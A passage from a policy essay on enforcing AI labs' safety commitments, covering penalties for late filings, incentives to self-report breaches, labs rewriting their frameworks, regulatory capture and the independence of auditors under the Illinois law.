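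The regulator might mistake confusion for deceit. For example, a manager might sincerely tell an inspector that a test had finished when another team had cancelled it. If honest mistakes brought huge penalties, staff would write less down and managers would avoid asking questions. Illinois exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which seems right. A regulator should also require labs to keep logs of their tests, so that a lab can't escape the concealment penalty by keeping no records.

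Counting small breaches together makes it harder for a lab to exploit forgiveness one breach at a time. Blundell and colleagues' model of American air-pollution enforcement suggests that escalating penalties for repeat violators greatly reduces pollution damage. But a simple count would be unfair to AI labs that release more models. A lab that files four of 200 required reports late has a better record than one that files two of ten late, so the regulator should compare rates. It could also give self-reported breaches less weight so that labs don't stop reporting to protect their record. When a lab rewrites its framework, the regulator should keep the old record, or each new version would erase the lab's earlier breaches.

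It is less clear whether regulators should keep tolerance bands secret. Secrecy would stop labs planning around the band, but it is hard to reconcile with fairness, since the regulator could fine one lab for doing what a competitor had done without penalty. The band also wouldn't stay secret. If the regulator consistently tolerated some number of days between zero and seven, a lab could find the number with three late filings by halving the range each time. Former officials working at a lab might already know it.

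A better version is for the regulator to announce that every late filing will get a response, without specifying what the response will be. Companies would reasonably object to the uncertainty, but the burden seems small for a rule as clear as a deadline, because a lab can avoid it by filing on time. The burden would be larger where the rule is ambiguous, and the regulator should settle the meaning of such rules before punishing anyone.

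The last rule would allow no leniency for a breach that could lead to a catastrophe, since a regulator can't undo a pandemic by fining the company afterwards. Yet these are the breaches a regulator most needs to hear about quickly. A lab that realises it has released a dangerous model may delay calling the regulator if the penalty is the same either way. The rule could also leave little room for leniency, because almost any missing safety test might have revealed a catastrophic risk.

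The regulator can punish reported breaches severely and still give labs a reason to report them. In the example with a $1.5 billion fine and 10% detection, it could charge $100 million for a reported breach. That is twenty times the lab's gain, but $50 million less than the expected fine for staying silent. The regulator should never waive the whole penalty for these breaches and should always require immediate correction, but it should charge less when a lab reports a breach before the regulator finds it.

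### Few labs and rewritable promises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. With so few competitors, leniency towards one lab would directly affect the others. If the regulator forgives one company's skipped test and delays a competitor's launch over a similar breach, it may decide which of them wins a market.

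Competition also affects how much a lab gains by skipping a test, and a regulator may be able to reduce that gain. Homewood and colleagues argue that publishing the results of compliance reviews could ease the pressure to release untested models, since each lab would have evidence that its competitors were taking precautions too. In the worked example, where a lab gains $5 million by skipping a test and has a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, skipping would become unprofitable if the gain fell below $2 million or the chance of detection rose above 25%. Publishing the results would only help if they were believable, and one lab that refused a review could undo much of the benefit.

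Labs can also avoid a breach by changing the commitment. In Illinois, a lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This wording seems to let a lab drop a test, release the model and explain the change almost a month later. The report that the lab must publish with the model would limit this, because the report has to summarise the lab's risk assessments. A simple fix would be to judge each release by the framework that was public when testing began.

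That repair wouldn't stop a lab from promising less in the first place. In September 2026, a coalition that included consumer and AI safety groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits. Labs couldn't rewrite government standards, but officials would have to update them as models changed, and those officials may know less than the labs about which tests still work.

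All of this depends on staffing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a federal check on new models would be effective only if the agency running it could keep up with every frontier release. Illinois charges the labs for the cost of administering its Act, which should ease the budget problem, but the regulator still has to find people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. A short-staffed regulator should probably forgive late paperwork quickly and spend the time it saves checking whether labs ran their most important tests.

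### The risk of capture

Capture can happen without bribery, because a supervisor who depends on a lab's engineers to explain its systems may gradually come to see problems as they do. Wills thinks the danger is greatest when companies can pay much more than the government, as AI labs can. An official who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to treat that lab's late evaluation as an honest mistake. Forgiveness makes this hard to notice, because a warning given as a favour looks the same on file as a sensible one.

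Companies can also influence the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

The Illinois case is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to the Daily Herald. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could conduct an audit and what it should cover. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Clearer rules for auditors may well have improved the law. A lab could also sincerely support regulation, since it has less to lose by being cautious when its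 rivals are bound by the same rule.

Auditors face the same pressures as officials, often stronger ones. Homewood and colleagues warn that a small audit firm may depend heavily on one large client. An auditor with three AI labs as clients could lose a third of its revenue by upsetting one. Illinois forbids labs from paying for a favourable result, but a lab still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, whose reports missed most of the breaches.

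Supporters of private auditing expect competition to help. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve audits if verifiers are actually held accountable, but otherwise they may compete by going easy on their clients. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five labs to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent, though they would bring back the risk of capture inside the agency.

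Gujarat's reforms would be cheap to copy for so few companies. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all the labs contribute to. Rechecking a fifth of the audits would mean rechecking one lab a year, and the labs shouldn't know in advance which one.

To hold its own staff accountable, the regulator could publish every decision to forgive a breach, with reasons. That would expose favouritism, but it would also let every lab see how much the regulator tolerates. A confidential record, open to a legislature's auditors, would avoid that problem. The auditors could check whether officials treat similar breaches alike, and whether lenient officials later take jobs at the labs they forgave.
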